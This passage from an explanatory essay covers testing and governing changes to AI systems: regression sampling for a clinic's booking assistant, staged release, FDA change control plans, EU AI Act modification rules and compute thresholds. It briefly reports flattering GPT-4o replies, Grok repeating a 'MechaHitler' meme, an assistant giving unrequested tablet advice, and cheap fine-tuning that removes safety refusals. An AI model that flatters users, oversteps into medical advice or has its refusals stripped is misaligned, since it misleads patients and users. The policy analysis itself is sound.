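
Reading 1,530 replies at ten seconds each takes a doctor over four hours. Sending the same messages to both versions can reduce the work. If the new version fails on every message that the old one fails on, any additional failures can be attributed to the change, and about 400 messages are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%. This is the best case, because a model's replies also vary by chance.

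Such a test can miss the combined effect of a series of small edits. Suppose five edits each add half a percentage point, taking the rate from 1% to 3.5%. With 765 conversations per version, the test would detect any single step at most about one time in seven. Staff should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed baseline, such as the last version that passed a full review.

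### Tests outside the task

The manager tested whether his prompt made the assistant warmer, and it did. Testing for warmth gave him no reason to ask about morning tablets. Because all the assistant's tasks share one prompt and one set of weights, a change meant for one task can affect any other.

The effect can also spread from one system to another. Schnurr describes an imaginary hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor retrains its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the old version classed 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new one classes 120. The ward system now monitors 80 patients less closely than before, although nobody has changed it or tested its looser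 thresholds on patients like these.

For the clinic, targeted messages find known dangers much faster than random ones. If the new prompt gives advice in half of conversations about morning tablets, the chance that ten such conversations contain none is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Ten well-chosen messages can therefore do what 4,350 random ones do, but only if somebody thinks to test that subject. The clinic's test collection should contain messages for every bound and every failure so far, plus a random sample of real traffic to cover subjects nobody thought of.

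Those subjects can be odd. Willison quotes xAI's explanation of a fault in Grok 4, which launched that July. The model had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and found a viral meme about the "MechaHitler" posts. Few testers would have thought to ask a chatbot its surname. The fault also shows a limit of rolling back, since xAI could delete the old instructions but not the posts about what they had caused.

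### Release and records

Even a careful test covers only the messages in the collection, so the next step is to give the new version to a small share of users first. A company with two million conversations a day can send 1% of them to the new version and have 20,000 to study by evening. At the clinic, 5% of 2,000 conversations a month is only 100, so collecting 765 would take nearly eight months. The clinic can limit harm more easily by running a new version only during the receptionist's hours for the first week and having a doctor read every conversation that mentions a medicine.

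Releasing a change in stages helps only if someone measures the right thing between stages. OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a slower release judged by the same ratings would still have reached everyone.

The record of each change should contain the full text or version number of everything in use, the old setting, the reason, both names, the test results and the time of release. The reason matters because a later manager who finds an awkward sentence in the prompt will probably delete it unless they can see in the record which breach it prevents. Staff also need to be able to look up which version answered a particular patient, because after a bad release the clinic has to call the patients who were misled.

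### Change plans approved by the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has built much of this procedure into its regulation of medical devices. A manufacturer whose change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally has to resubmit the device for review, which is impractical for software retrained every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

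The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a plan with three parts, and the version of August 2025 keeps all three:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and whether software or a person will carry it out.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
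- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. Releasing a new version that misses its pass mark would deviate from the plan. That generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan, for example to lower the pass mark after seeing the results, usually requires a new submission.

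The FDA's guidance illustrates such plans with example scenarios, including skin-lesion and ventilator software, but doesn't name an approved product. The FDA is unlikely to review the clinic's booking assistant, but the clinic's doctors could write a plan in the same form. One entry might allow the supplier's next model to replace the current one if it has at most 14 breaches in 765 test conversations. A model with a true breach rate of 1% would pass about 99 times in 100, and one with a rate of 3% would pass about 3 times in 100. This test is stricter than the comparison above, which misses one such rise in five, because chance affects only the new version's count. It works only if the test conversations stay as difficult as the ones that produced the 1% rate.

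This arrangement suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee. It would not have stopped either of the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt, because people who ignore a review process will also ignore a plan. It also requires a regulator with enough staff to read each plan, and no one has proposed one for booking assistants.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line for high-risk systems, although these rules won't apply before December 2027. Schnurr explains that to count as a substantial modification, a change made after a system goes on sale must be one the maker did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the maker had the system assessed. The law treats a substantially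 modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the maker's duties.

Schnurr's examples show how hard it is to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. A retailer buys a tool that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs, then extends it to judge its own employees for promotion and adds an analysis of video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the personnel department only lowers the shortlist cut-off using a setting the vendor provided, because the risks to applicants may change even though the code and training data do not. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one and accuracy shifts noticeably, whether this counts depends largely on how broadly the vendor wrote its original assessment.

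Vendors therefore have a reason to describe as many future changes as they can in vague terms. The FDA guards against this better by insisting on a few specific changes, each with a test. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of changes that do and don't count, and its AI Office was still working on guidelines in June 2026. He also warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose tools into makers of high-risk systems. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a higher threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because a personnel officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a CV hasn't built a recruitment system.

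One advantage of the European law over a purely technical test is that it takes purpose into account. A clinic in the EU would probably become the provider of a high-risk system just by adding "decide which emergency patients the doctors should see first" to its assistant's prompt.

### The one-third criterion

Companies that supply general-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate duties. They must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model takes on these duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that the most capable models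 pose. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are roughly the model's weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it gives:

| Work | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
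| The one-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning by a small firm | 1 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Rewriting the system prompt | None | None |

The small firm's fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of five million. When a firm can't determine or estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, which for most models is a third of 10²³ operations. The firm would still need about 700 billion tokens to reach it. An earlier draft set the fixed threshold at only about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, but even that would take some 60 billion tokens to reach.

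Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. In the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, training on 5,000 ordinary examples removed most of an 8-billion-parameter model's safety score. At 200 tokens per example, that is a million tokens per pass, about the same as the small firm's job. Writing a new system prompt or compressing a model to 4 bits takes no training compute, yet either can change what the model refuses.

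Still, the threshold is used only to determine who must document a model, not to measure its behaviour. Writing a summary of the training data would not have kept the clinic's assistant from advising on tablets. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a deliberate way to spare most firms that adapt models. Firms whose modifications exceed it have to document only those modifications. The Commission concedes in the guidelines that few modifications may reach the threshold today, but it expects more to do so as people use more compute on them.

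A simple number also has advantages, because a firm can calculate it before starting work and two lawyers will get the same answer. The Stack reported that a Commission spokesperson made a similar point about a related threshold, for whether a model counts as general-purpose, which companies should find fairly easy to assess. A behavioural threshold would, oddly, make a firm's legal duties depend on which tests the regulator chose and partly on luck, since Fraser and colleagues got different safety results just by repeating a training run. One reply to the Commission's consultation, filed in the German parliament's lobby register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, prefers capability tests in principle but accepts compute for now because it gives legal certainty.

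The argument is weakest for the most capable models, where the duties include assessing and reducing systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original supplier can't foresee how a very large modification will change that risk, so the modifier must take on the duties. The original supplier remains responsible for small modifications, and must therefore anticipate that a stranger could remove the model's refusals with a few dollars of fine-tuning. If the model is available only through the supplier's own service, the supplier can test each customer's version or refuse to run it. It can do neither once the weights are public, and the person who removed the refusals has no duties under this criterion.

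The clinic could fall outside both sets of rules, because its assistant is probably not high-risk and its IT firm will never train on five trillion tokens. The owner therefore needs its own threshold. The simplest is zero, which means that any change to the weights, however little compute it takes, requires the full comparison. That rule is as easy to apply as the Commission's, and each comparison takes a doctor about four hours of reading.
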